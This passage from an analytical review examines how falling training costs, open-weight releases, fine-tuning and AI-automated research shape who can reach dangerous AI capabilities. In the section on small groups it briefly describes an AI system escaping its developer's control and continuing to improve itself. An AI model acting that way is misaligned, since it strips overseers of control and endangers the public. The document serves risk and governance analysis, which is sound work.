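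Their results also suggest that small developers use their compute less efficiently. Each of the ten major developers got more performance from the same compute than small developers did, by a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek and far more for Microsoft. At the frontier, however, the amount of compute explained most of the performance, with a share of 77% for the best model in the first part of their data and 88% for the best in the last part. The analysis does not directly test whether efficiency gains depend on scale, because its equation assumes that shared methods improve efficiency by the same factor in every training run.

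### Data and later training

Gundlach's team did not vary the training data, and better data may favour small models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) describes an experiment that paired public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The recipes covered network design and training settings. All the models were Transformers, trained with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12× gain over the six years, and better recipes gave 3.7×.

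With both changes together, the models needed 1.57× less compute each year to reach the same average score on ten fairly easy tests. That makes about 15× over six years, well short of the 44× expected if the two separate gains multiplied. The yearly rate is also much lower than 3×. At 1.57× a year, a developer limited to runs of this size would wait about fifteen years for the compute requirement to fall a thousandfold.

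Anyone who can download the text can get the gains from better data, and those gains may shrink in larger training runs. A small model has little capacity to spare, so poor text harms it more, whereas a large model may learn more from a bigger collection of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering improves results at small scale, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. If this holds generally, better data partly offsets the advantage that large developers get from scale-dependent methods. The podcast's experiment left out text written by other models and material from human experts, both of which developers now rely on heavily.

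Post-training is harder to judge because neither experiment included it. Much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This works only if the model already solves some of the problems, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones. It thinks these techniques are probably strongly scale-dependent, but acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive and that nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

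### The scale at which a capability becomes dangerous

A large developer can save more compute than a small one and still gain less capability from the savings, because each further increase in compute improves the model by less. If the fitted curve for the modern Transformer held at every scale, raising compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP would cut the loss by about 1.0, while raising it from 10²² to 10²⁴ would cut it by about 0.3. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue from these diminishing returns that models trained on limited budgets will eventually come close to the best ones, even if the largest companies keep increasing their compute exponentially faster.

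Whether the gap closes depends partly on how one measures it. Test scores can't rise above 100%, so two models that both keep improving must end up with similar scores. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this point and extends it to inference, where extra computation improves performance predictably at first and then by less and less. Two models with nearly the same test score could still perform differently on tasks the test doesn't cover.

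Misuse depends on whether a model passes a particular level of capability, not on how close it comes to the best model. Suppose models first become able to give serious help with a biological weapon at 10²⁶ FLOP. A follower then needs 10²⁶ / *f*(10²⁶) FLOP, where *f* is the efficiency gain of later methods over the first developer's at a given scale. A gain of 1,000× would reduce the requirement to 10²³ FLOP, or about a month's work for a hundred GPUs. A gain of 10× would reduce it only to 10²⁵ FLOP, or about eight years' work for the same GPUs. None of these studies measured the compute at which a dangerous capability appears, and the experimental runs used about nine orders of magnitude less compute than the 10²⁶ FLOP in this example.

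## Who can afford a given capability, and who stays ahead

How far a capability spreads through training depends on how many developers can afford the training run that reproduces it. Cheaper training lets more developers reproduce the capability, but it also helps the developers who already spend the most. Pilz and colleagues built their model to separate these two effects.

### One improvement, two effects

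The model began with *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which considers what would happen if AI systems could learn as much from less data. The paper found it only partly true that large firms would lose the protection their huge datasets gave them.

The paper models a system's performance as *f*(*d*), where *d* is the amount of data. More data always improves performance, but beyond some point each addition helps less. A more efficient method makes *d* as useful as a larger amount *g*(*d*) was before, so performance rises to *f*(*g*(*d*)). A given level of performance then takes less data, which the paper calls the access effect, and a given dataset yields better performance, which it calls the performance effect. Both firms with little data and the firm with the most therefore benefit.

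Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to money. They combine hardware price performance *f*ₕ and algorithmic efficiency *f*ₐ into a single function, compute investment efficiency, which gives the performance that *i* dollars can buy:

*p* = *f_c*(*i*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Chips and methods both improve, so *f_c*(*i*) rises every year for every *i*. On a graph of performance against investment, the curve moves left because a fixed capability costs less (the access effect) and up because a fixed budget trains a better model (the performance effect).

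### Three developers and one capability

Pilz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of developer. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as small AI companies or large firms that add AI to their products, spend substantial sums without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academic researchers and small collaborations.

Suppose a model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a fixed level. At first, nobody can afford a model that good. After one round of efficiency improvements, a large investor can afford one. After another round, a secondary actor can, and eventually an individual can too. By then, the large investor is far beyond X. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, add a more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investor has already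 reached by the time the secondary actor reaches X.

Efficiency gains can give a capability to a few firms before it spreads to others. Tucker and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which become a mass product only above some level of performance. If an improvement lifts only one or two firms above that level, they have the market to themselves until others reach it.

The basic model assumes that each developer spends the same amount every year, all developers benefit equally from better chips and methods, and each uses only models it trained. The last assumption fails when developers use open-weight or stolen models. Whether the leader's advantage grows or shrinks depends mostly on whether the first two hold.

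### What happens to a $100 million training run

Suppose a capability requires a $100 million training run today. If hardware price performance improves 1.4× a year, doubling about every two years, and algorithmic progress is 3× a year, the cost of reproducing the capability falls by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 each year. It reaches $1 million after log 100 / log 4.2 ≈ 3.2 years. If algorithmic progress is 10× a year, the cost falls 14-fold each year and reaches $1 million after about 1.7 years.

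| Cost of reproducing the capability | Time at 3× algorithmic progress | Time at 10× algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
| $1 million | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| $100,000 | 4.8 years | 2.6 years |
| $10,000 | 6.4 years | 3.5 years |

A start-up might pay $1 million for a training run, and a determined individual might pay $10,000. In the faster case, the individual is less than two years behind the start-up.

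If the leader still spends $100 million when the start-up reproduces its old model, it can buy a hundred times as much compute as the start-up and use the same methods. But Epoch AI estimates that training costs at the frontier rise 3.5× a year. At that rate, the leader's budget would reach about $5.6 billion after 3.2 years, or 5,600 times the start-up's. In the case of faster algorithmic progress, it would reach about $890 million after 1.7 years, or 890 times the start-up's. The leader's spending advantage is smaller in the faster case because it has had less time to raise its budget before the start-up reproduces the old model.

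Rising budgets also delay the spread of later capabilities, because their prices have further to fall. If next year's new capability needs a $350 million training run, the price takes 4.1 years to reach $1 million at the slower rate, or 2.2 years at the faster one.

Small training runs may get less benefit from new methods than these rates suggest. The cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has fallen 2.5× a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware, based on figures from a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, using eight rented GPUs for three hours. At this rate, the cost of a $100 million run would take about five years to fall to $1 million.

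Much of that fall had little to do with algorithms. According to *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, the price of a given amount of computation dropped roughly tenfold between 2019 and Karpathy's first replication in 2024. Evidence from one small, early model can't establish the rate for today's frontier models, but it is a reason to treat the table's times as optimistic for a hobbyist.

### How long the leaders' budgets can grow

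The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Early in 2025, many commentators expected that if everyone could train models this efficiently, AI companies would need fewer GPUs and spend less on chips.

Epoch AI argued that spending would rise instead. V3's main innovations, such as a more efficient way of handling text the model has already processed, should also work in the largest training runs. They raise the performance a company can expect from a huge run, which makes the run more worthwhile. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, by contrast mostly has an access effect. It helps followers copy existing capabilities but does little to advance the frontier.

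Epoch AI notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving quickly. This refutes the idea that better methods always reduce spending, but it doesn't prove that better methods caused the rise. Spending has kept growing since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. These figures include running models for customers as well as training them.

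The same essay gives a reason the growth might stop. Computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. The share then fell, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. AI spending could follow the same path if today's chatbots are close to a finished product. It could rise much further if AI systems can replace human labour across many industries, which Epoch AI's author expects.

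The supply of chips is another limit. Epoch AI estimates that compute in frontier training runs has grown 5× a year since 2020. According to its *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024. Leading companies can outpace the supply for a while by taking a larger share of the chips or by training for longer, but eventually their training runs can grow no faster than the supply. Their advantage over a developer with a fixed budget would then still widen, but more slowly.

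### A forecast from 2024

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2024) made a calculation like the worked example. He put the cost of GPT-4's final training run in 2022 at $50 million. He assumed that the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every 8.4 months and that hardware price performance doubles every 2.1 years. Under these assumptions, the cost of training a model with a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 3.7 each year, so a model equivalent to GPT-4 would cost $4 million to train in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026.

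Over the same period, the price of the most expensive run would double every 9.7 months, reaching about $300 million in 2024 and $1.5 billion in 2026. Scharre warned that these figures were extensions of current trends, not predictions. He also calculated that if spending growth gradually slows, a frontier run would cost $1.2 billion in 2027, compared with $3.6 billion in his main projection.

Scharre's main projection for frontier training costs now looks too high. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to track the cost of the most expensive training run over time. By July 2026 that cost had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas Scharre's main projection implied a thirtyfold rise. His slower projection, about $700 million in 2026, is much closer. The comparison is rough because leading companies publish so little that the database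 may miss their largest runs. Poleg's figures also count only the share of the hardware's cost that a run uses up.

Tenfold growth in about three years is a little over 2× a year, well below Epoch AI's headline rate of 3.5×. If the leader in the worked example only doubled its budget each year, it would be spending about $920 million when the start-up caught up in the slower case and $340 million in the faster one. Both amounts are still hundreds of times the start-up's budget.

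The other half of Scharre's forecast, the falling price of a GPT-4 equivalent, is harder to check. He expected compute savings of about sevenfold by 2024. DeepSeek's tenfold saving at the end of that year is roughly consistent with this, although the comparison was with Llama 3 405B. Estimates for 2026 vary widely. Starting from $50 million in 2022, the price would fall to about $1.3 million at the rate observed for GPT-2, $250,000 at Scharre's rate, and $1,300 if it fell 14-fold every year. The last figure is hard to believe for a model of GPT-4's general ability. The 10× rate of algorithmic progress may be right for recent catch-up over a year or two, but compounding it over four or five years produces prices too unreliable to plan around without direct evidence.

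### What the price of compute leaves out

Each of these prices covers one successful training run. Scharre put the full cost of a frontier model in 2024, including earlier runs and experiments, at around $100 million, about twice his estimate for GPT-4's final run. A follower can skip some of this work but still has to find settings that work on its own equipment. Karpathy's $73 also excludes the labour behind the code. Many of the improvements came from another public project whose contributors had been competing to train a similar model faster.

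Large training runs also need experienced engineers to divide the work among thousands of chips. As the cluster grows, it gets harder to keep some chips from waiting for others. Scharre suggests that a shortage of people who can manage such a run may hold some start-ups back as much as a shortage of money. Assembling such a team takes much longer than renting a hundred GPUs, which a developer can do in an afternoon.

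Good data may be scarce too. Pilz and colleagues thought that data did not yet limit general-purpose models, but they cited a projection that developers could run out of high-quality text by 2026. Data matters more in specialised fields, where useful records may be few or private. A company with exclusive records could keep a lead there even if compute became almost free. Better algorithms partly offset this, because they often reduce the data a model needs as well as the compute.

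The model's assumption that everyone benefits equally from new methods has also become less realistic. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Other developers can get unpublished methods through leaks, by hiring staff who know them, or by rediscovering them independently. Google, Meta and Amazon also design some of their own chips, which probably cost them less to use than they would cost outside customers.

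Private methods matter less at the frontier than below it, so Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals. If so, secrecy does more to delay cheap copies than to help the leader reach greater capabilities. How long it delays them depends on how quickly others find the same methods.

### Ceilings and diminishing returns

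Leaders stay ahead in performance only as long as extra compute improves their results, and for some tasks it no longer does. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the performance effect has almost nothing left to improve. The access effect continues, and smaller developers catch up. Improvements can also stop being useful before performance reaches its technical limit. If a voice-controlled device needs to recognise only a fixed list of commands, its owner gains nothing when the software gets better at rare words.

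Even then, the original leader may keep its customers, for example by building the model into products they already use. The last small gains in performance can also be worth a great deal. Tucker and colleagues give the example of face recognition, which has to be extremely reliable before customers can use it to authorise payments.

Most AI systems have no obvious ceiling, but they do have the diminishing returns on which Gundlach and colleagues base their prediction of convergence in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. Their model compares two developers who both start with $1,000. One always spends that amount and the other raises its spending 3.57× a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4× a year and algorithms that improve 2.8× a year. Loss depends on effective compute *C*, meaning actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods:

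*L* = 1070 · *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The developer with the growing budget gains an advantage that peaks after a little over three years, when its loss is about 0.20 lower than the other developer's. The gap then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, because both developers are approaching the loss floor of 1.7 and the faster one's gains diminish sooner. If loss responds to compute as weakly as an earlier scaling law suggested, the peak comes after about ten years instead.

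If the investment trend continued, the growing budget would reach about $340 million after ten years and more than $100 trillion after twenty, so the trend must end at some point. By then, nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the small developer's distance to the floor, so the forecast depends much less on continued investment growth than on hardware and algorithms improving at the assumed rates for two decades.

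The argument also depends on loss being the right measure. The floor of 1.7 is the lowest loss any model can reach when predicting a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and model-written text can teach a model things that human text does not contain. The paper acknowledges that its argument may not hold in these cases, or in contests where a small advantage decides who wins.

The paper's own evidence is mixed. Among models that customers could rent for between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text), the gap to the best score on MMLU-Pro narrowed sharply. But this comparison covers running models on a small budget, not training them. For training, the paper had only parameter counts as a rough substitute for compute, and by that measure the gap looked constant or growing.

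### The same gap on two scales

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a 2026 paper from the same research group, qualifies the group's earlier conclusion. It proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score. On measures without a limit, the gap generally closes only if performance rises more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow. Otherwise a gap remains and may grow.

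A simple case shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a task consists of separate steps and fails if any step fails. A small developer's model gets 1% of steps wrong and the leader's gets 0.1% wrong. Later both error rates fall tenfold.

| | Small developer | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 10-step task, before | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| Success on a 10-step task, after | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Longest task with an even chance of success, before | 69 steps | 693 steps |
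| Longest task with an even chance of success, after | 693 steps | 6,931 steps |

The leader's advantage on short tasks has almost disappeared, but the absolute gap in the length of task each model can manage has grown tenfold.

The paper finds the same pattern in a stylised calculation with data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In the calculation, the frontier's lead in time horizon keeps growing, but its lead in success rate on tasks of a fixed length (four minutes, one hour or four hours) rises and later falls. In chess, for example, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so more compute adds nothing against human opponents, though it can still help one chess program beat another.

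The two theories are therefore compatible. Pilz and colleagues are probably right that the largest spenders will keep reaching new capabilities first, and Gundlach and colleagues are probably right that large and small developers will eventually do about equally well on a fixed task. Recent evidence is consistent with both theories but is not a good test of either. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in its index of cyber capability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the level closed models were at six to seven months earlier. That is a short delay behind a frontier that is still moving. But Z.ai is a well-funded company, so its progress is weak evidence of what someone with $1,000 a year to spend could do.

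### Why a steady lead leaves the danger in place

The danger from Capability X depends on how many people have it and what they do with it, not on how far ahead the leader is. When the secondary actor in the three-developer model reaches X, it can do everything that made X dangerous when only the leader had it, even if the leader has since reached Y. Y will spread later in the same way.

The number of developers matters even if almost all of them are careful. Suppose each developer with a given capability had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. With ten developers, the yearly risk of at least one disaster would be nearly 10%, and with a hundred it would be about 63%. The leader's larger budget reduces this risk only if the leader uses its stronger models to protect everyone else in time.

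How much a lead helps defenders depends on the kind of harm. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* lists some misuses, such as reproducing a software vulnerability or automating a phishing campaign, for which most of the harm may become possible once a model passes a fixed level of capability. Other quantities have no obvious limit, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of the attack, and the ability to adapt to an active defender. A large compute advantage could remain useful against attackers who are limited in scale, speed, or adaptability.

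Gundlach and colleagues use the term "governance window" for the period in which only a few large developers have a major advantage. During this period, governments have few organisations to oversee, and those organisations can learn to handle a capability before it becomes common. A small group can also use the period to accumulate power. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a safety-minded organisation could lengthen the window by investing heavily and reaching powerful systems well before everyone else.

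In the cost model, all of that extra time comes from the leader reaching X sooner. The leader's training budget doesn't directly change chip prices or the quality of available methods, which determine when a developer can train a model with X for $1 million. If the leader's work also produces better methods that others adopt, the $1 million developer reaches X earlier too, and the leader loses some of the extra time.

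## If AI systems speed up the research

Published rates of algorithmic progress mostly cover years when people did the research. AI companies now give more of this work to AI systems, which write code, run experiments and generate training data. If better systems find better methods sooner, and those methods produce still better systems, progress could speed up. Dangerous capabilities would then become cheap sooner than they would at past rates.

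### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen once AI systems could do all the work of AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They call progress that keeps accelerating under those conditions a "software intelligence explosion". Their starting point is that the hardware used to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The first systems able to do all the research might be slow, but even if one needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts.

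Suppose, as a simple model, that one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and that two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can run two researchers. Later improvements are harder to find. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second takes six papers, or three months' work for two researchers, and the third takes 18 papers, or four and a half months' work for four, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, progress speeds up. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and in the model efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. But physical limits would slow progress before then.

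Successive doublings of software efficiency get faster if each takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slower if each takes more. Eth and Davidson express this with a returns parameter, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *A* is efficiency and *E* is cumulative research effort, *A* ∝ *E*^*r*. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long.

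| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, if the first takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days each |
| 3 | 0.63 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days |

Progress could be very fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.7, efficiency rises 32-fold in about 300 days, faster than the current best guess of 10-fold a year.

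Researchers estimate *r* by comparing the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. For image recognition, this gives about 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements that these figures miss, such as better post-training, Eth and Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, because all the estimates come from periods when computing power was growing. Within that range, progress could either accelerate or fade.

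### What could slow the loop

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments. If the number of researchers grew a hundredfold without a similar increase in chips, most of the researchers would be waiting for results.

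Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient methods also reduce the compute that experiments need, and that researchers can often predict the result of a large run from small ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI systems could also design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute was inconclusive.

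Training time is the other main constraint. A frontier run can take months, and an improvement that requires a new run can't help with research until that run ends. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay as one of the quantities that determine how quickly the feedback takes effect. Eth and Davidson expect training time to postpone an explosion rather than prevent one, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. For example, a 30-fold gain could allow a run that takes a third of the time and has ten times the effective compute. Developers could also rely more on changes that need no long run, such as better prompts or short periods of extra training.

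Scale-dependent improvements raise a deeper problem, because the usual estimates of *r* attribute gains to research effort that may have come from larger training runs. If most of the historical saving in compute came from using a few inventions at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, *r* would be lower on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme equation, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better methods don't improve capability until the developer gets more compute.

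They also suggest a reply to this objection. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because runs were growing and they had little reason to look for others. AI systems working with fixed compute might look for different methods and find them. Forethought adds that larger runs may open up new methods that nobody could have tested before. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might therefore have many more improvements to find than one that began at 10²⁷. Epoch AI's review concludes that the evidence on scale makes an explosion less likely, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year. It also notes that the objection may not apply to better training data, which could improve models without larger runs.

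### What the laboratories report

The most detailed figures on automated research come from Anthropic. In September 2026 it published an index that rates its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude, the company's AI model, led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

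Cunningham and colleagues collect several other measures, which also rest on what companies or workers say about themselves:

| Measure | Reported figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from Claude at Anthropic | About 4× | Staff estimates |
| Productivity gain among technical workers surveyed by METR | 1.4× to 2× | Workers' own estimates |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8× | Company data |
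| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running coding models, over six months | 100× | Company statement, July 2026 |

None of these figures measures how much faster algorithms are improving. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the other work. But people still have to check the results, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

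Staff estimates are weak evidence too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case on the risks of automated research and found the conclusion inadequately supported. It criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier work showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nearly all the evidence comes from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, so outsiders can do little to check the companies' claims.

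### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use the available figures to estimate whether progress could already sustain its own acceleration. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns parameter *r*, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI capability to better algorithms. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both appear to have grown about 3× a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and on that index the third quantity is about 6.5. The response of research effort to better AI must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

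Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point corresponds to a productivity multiplier of 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. On this basis, the paper concludes that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration.

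That conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If algorithmic progress is 10× a year while research inputs grow 3×, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, which is below the 9% estimate. But the fourfold gain behind that estimate is probably too high. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds, and human labour is only one part of research effort. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so the recent gain could be larger. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, for example, the gain would be 19% per point. The calculation is reasonable evidence that AI had not set off an explosion by mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about the next year or two, and the paper predicts that the effect will strengthen.

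An acceleration might also be limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Even within AI research, progress could come in spurts. If two necessary steps each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Further gains then depend on the other step.

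### The largest developers could pull far ahead

A company with more chips can run more automated researchers and test more of their ideas. Suppose two laboratories start with the same methods, but one has ten times the compute and gets ten times as much research done. If the leader takes a month to double its efficiency, the follower takes ten months. By then, the leader's efficiency has risen about 32-fold if *r* is 0.7, or 1,024-fold if *r* is 1. If *r* is 3, the leader reaches the limits of the technology in less than three months.

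Ten times as many researchers would probably produce less than ten times as much progress, because some would duplicate each other's work. A company's lead lasts only if it keeps its methods secret. Large experiments would help the leading company spot improvements whose benefits depend on scale. For example, Forethought points out that at today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM.

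A longer lead would not necessarily give governments more time to prepare. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) note that the British and American government institutes at the time tested models only before external release and could not track the systems that companies used for their own research. A dangerous capability could therefore exist inside a company for months before any government knew about it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that companies promptly tell their governments about catastrophic risks from such systems.

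### Small groups could find the savings themselves

Automated research could also help small groups if a model capable of it became widely available. A group without experienced researchers could have the model look for cheaper ways to train a dangerous system. Clymer and colleagues warn that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without recruiting a team of experts. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might also keep improving itself and become dangerous only months or years later.

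They define a threshold at which AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little compute and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. They acknowledge that AI may never cross it. They define "little compute" as less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training, so a system could cross the threshold and still be useless to anyone without a very large data centre.

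The returns parameter, *r*, shows how hard the task would be for a group working alone. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP with the best available methods, and the group can use only 10²³. It needs a hundredfold efficiency gain, which takes 100^(1/*r*) times all the research the field has done so far. That is a hundred times as much if *r* is 1, and ten times if *r* is 2. A few copies of a model on a hundred GPUs could do that much research only if each were far more productive than a human expert. The group might need much less research if it wanted a single narrow skill for which it could generate good training data.

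Early experiments suggest that AI agents find some speedups cheaply and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements for less but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. A small group could afford that, but it would get only modest speedups. More capable models may get further before they stall, and speedups on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

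On present evidence, automated research is more likely to widen the leaders' advantage than to let small groups make major discoveries on their own. But a single leak or publication could give those groups most of a leader's efficiency gains.

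## Getting a capable model without a full training run

The prices given so far are for training a model from scratch, but most people who have a capable model did not train it. An actor can also download a released model, adapt it with a little further training, use a stronger model's answers to improve a weaker one, or steal the weights or methods. Each route takes far less compute than a full training run, so the spread of a capability depends on release and copying as well as on the price of training.

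### Downloading a released model

Downloading a model costs almost nothing, and the main expense is the hardware to run it. The eight-GPU machine that Karpathy rented cost about $24 an hour. A model with a terabyte of weights may need two such machines, which would cost about $35,000 for a month of continuous use. Smaller open models run on a single GPU.

Running a model privately takes ordinary system administration skills, and anyone who lacks them can pay a hosting company to run it. For example, Epoch AI lists test results for two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7, as run by the American hosts Fireworks and Together. A host can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which nobody can do when someone runs the model privately.

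Someone who downloads a model depends on what developers choose to release and when. Algorithmic progress helps by reducing the hardware needed to run a capable model, as well as the compute needed to train one. In Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models, the later one has 30 billion parameters and outperforms the earlier one, which has 72 billion, so it needs less than half the memory.

### How far open models trail closed ones

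Epoch AI has measured the delay twice with its Capabilities Index. The first study covered January 2023 to October 2025. For each level of the index, it measured the time between the first model of any kind to reach that level and the first open-weight model to do so. The average was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch AI's headline gives as three months. The delay varied widely. The open model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

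The second study covered 1 January to 28 May 2026 and used a different method. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The leader counted as not significantly better if the open model beat it in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. By this measure, open models were four months behind on average, or six months if the open model's central score has to be strictly higher than the leader's. The gap in scores averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

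The change from three months to four is small compared with the uncertainty, and the two methods differ, so it is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Both figures probably understate the true delay. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public ones. Developers of closed models also don't release some of their best models. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and has no score for it. A capability may therefore exist inside a company for months before the measured delay begins. The delay for a particular dangerous skill can also differ from the average over many benchmarks. In Epoch AI's cyber index, it is six to seven months.

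### Fine-tuning a released model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University prepared 10,750 examples in November 2024 to fine-tune Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B. If the average example were 2,000 tokens long, one pass through the set's 21.5 million tokens would take 6 × 72 billion × 21.5 million, or about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Alibaba's original training run took 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 800,000 times as much. Eight data-centre GPUs working at a third of their top speed could finish the pass in about an hour.

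Memory is often a tighter constraint than arithmetic, because training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. A common way to reduce the memory needed is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. A competent programmer can do this with public tools. Good training examples are harder to get, and in a specialised field someone with expert knowledge has to write or check them.

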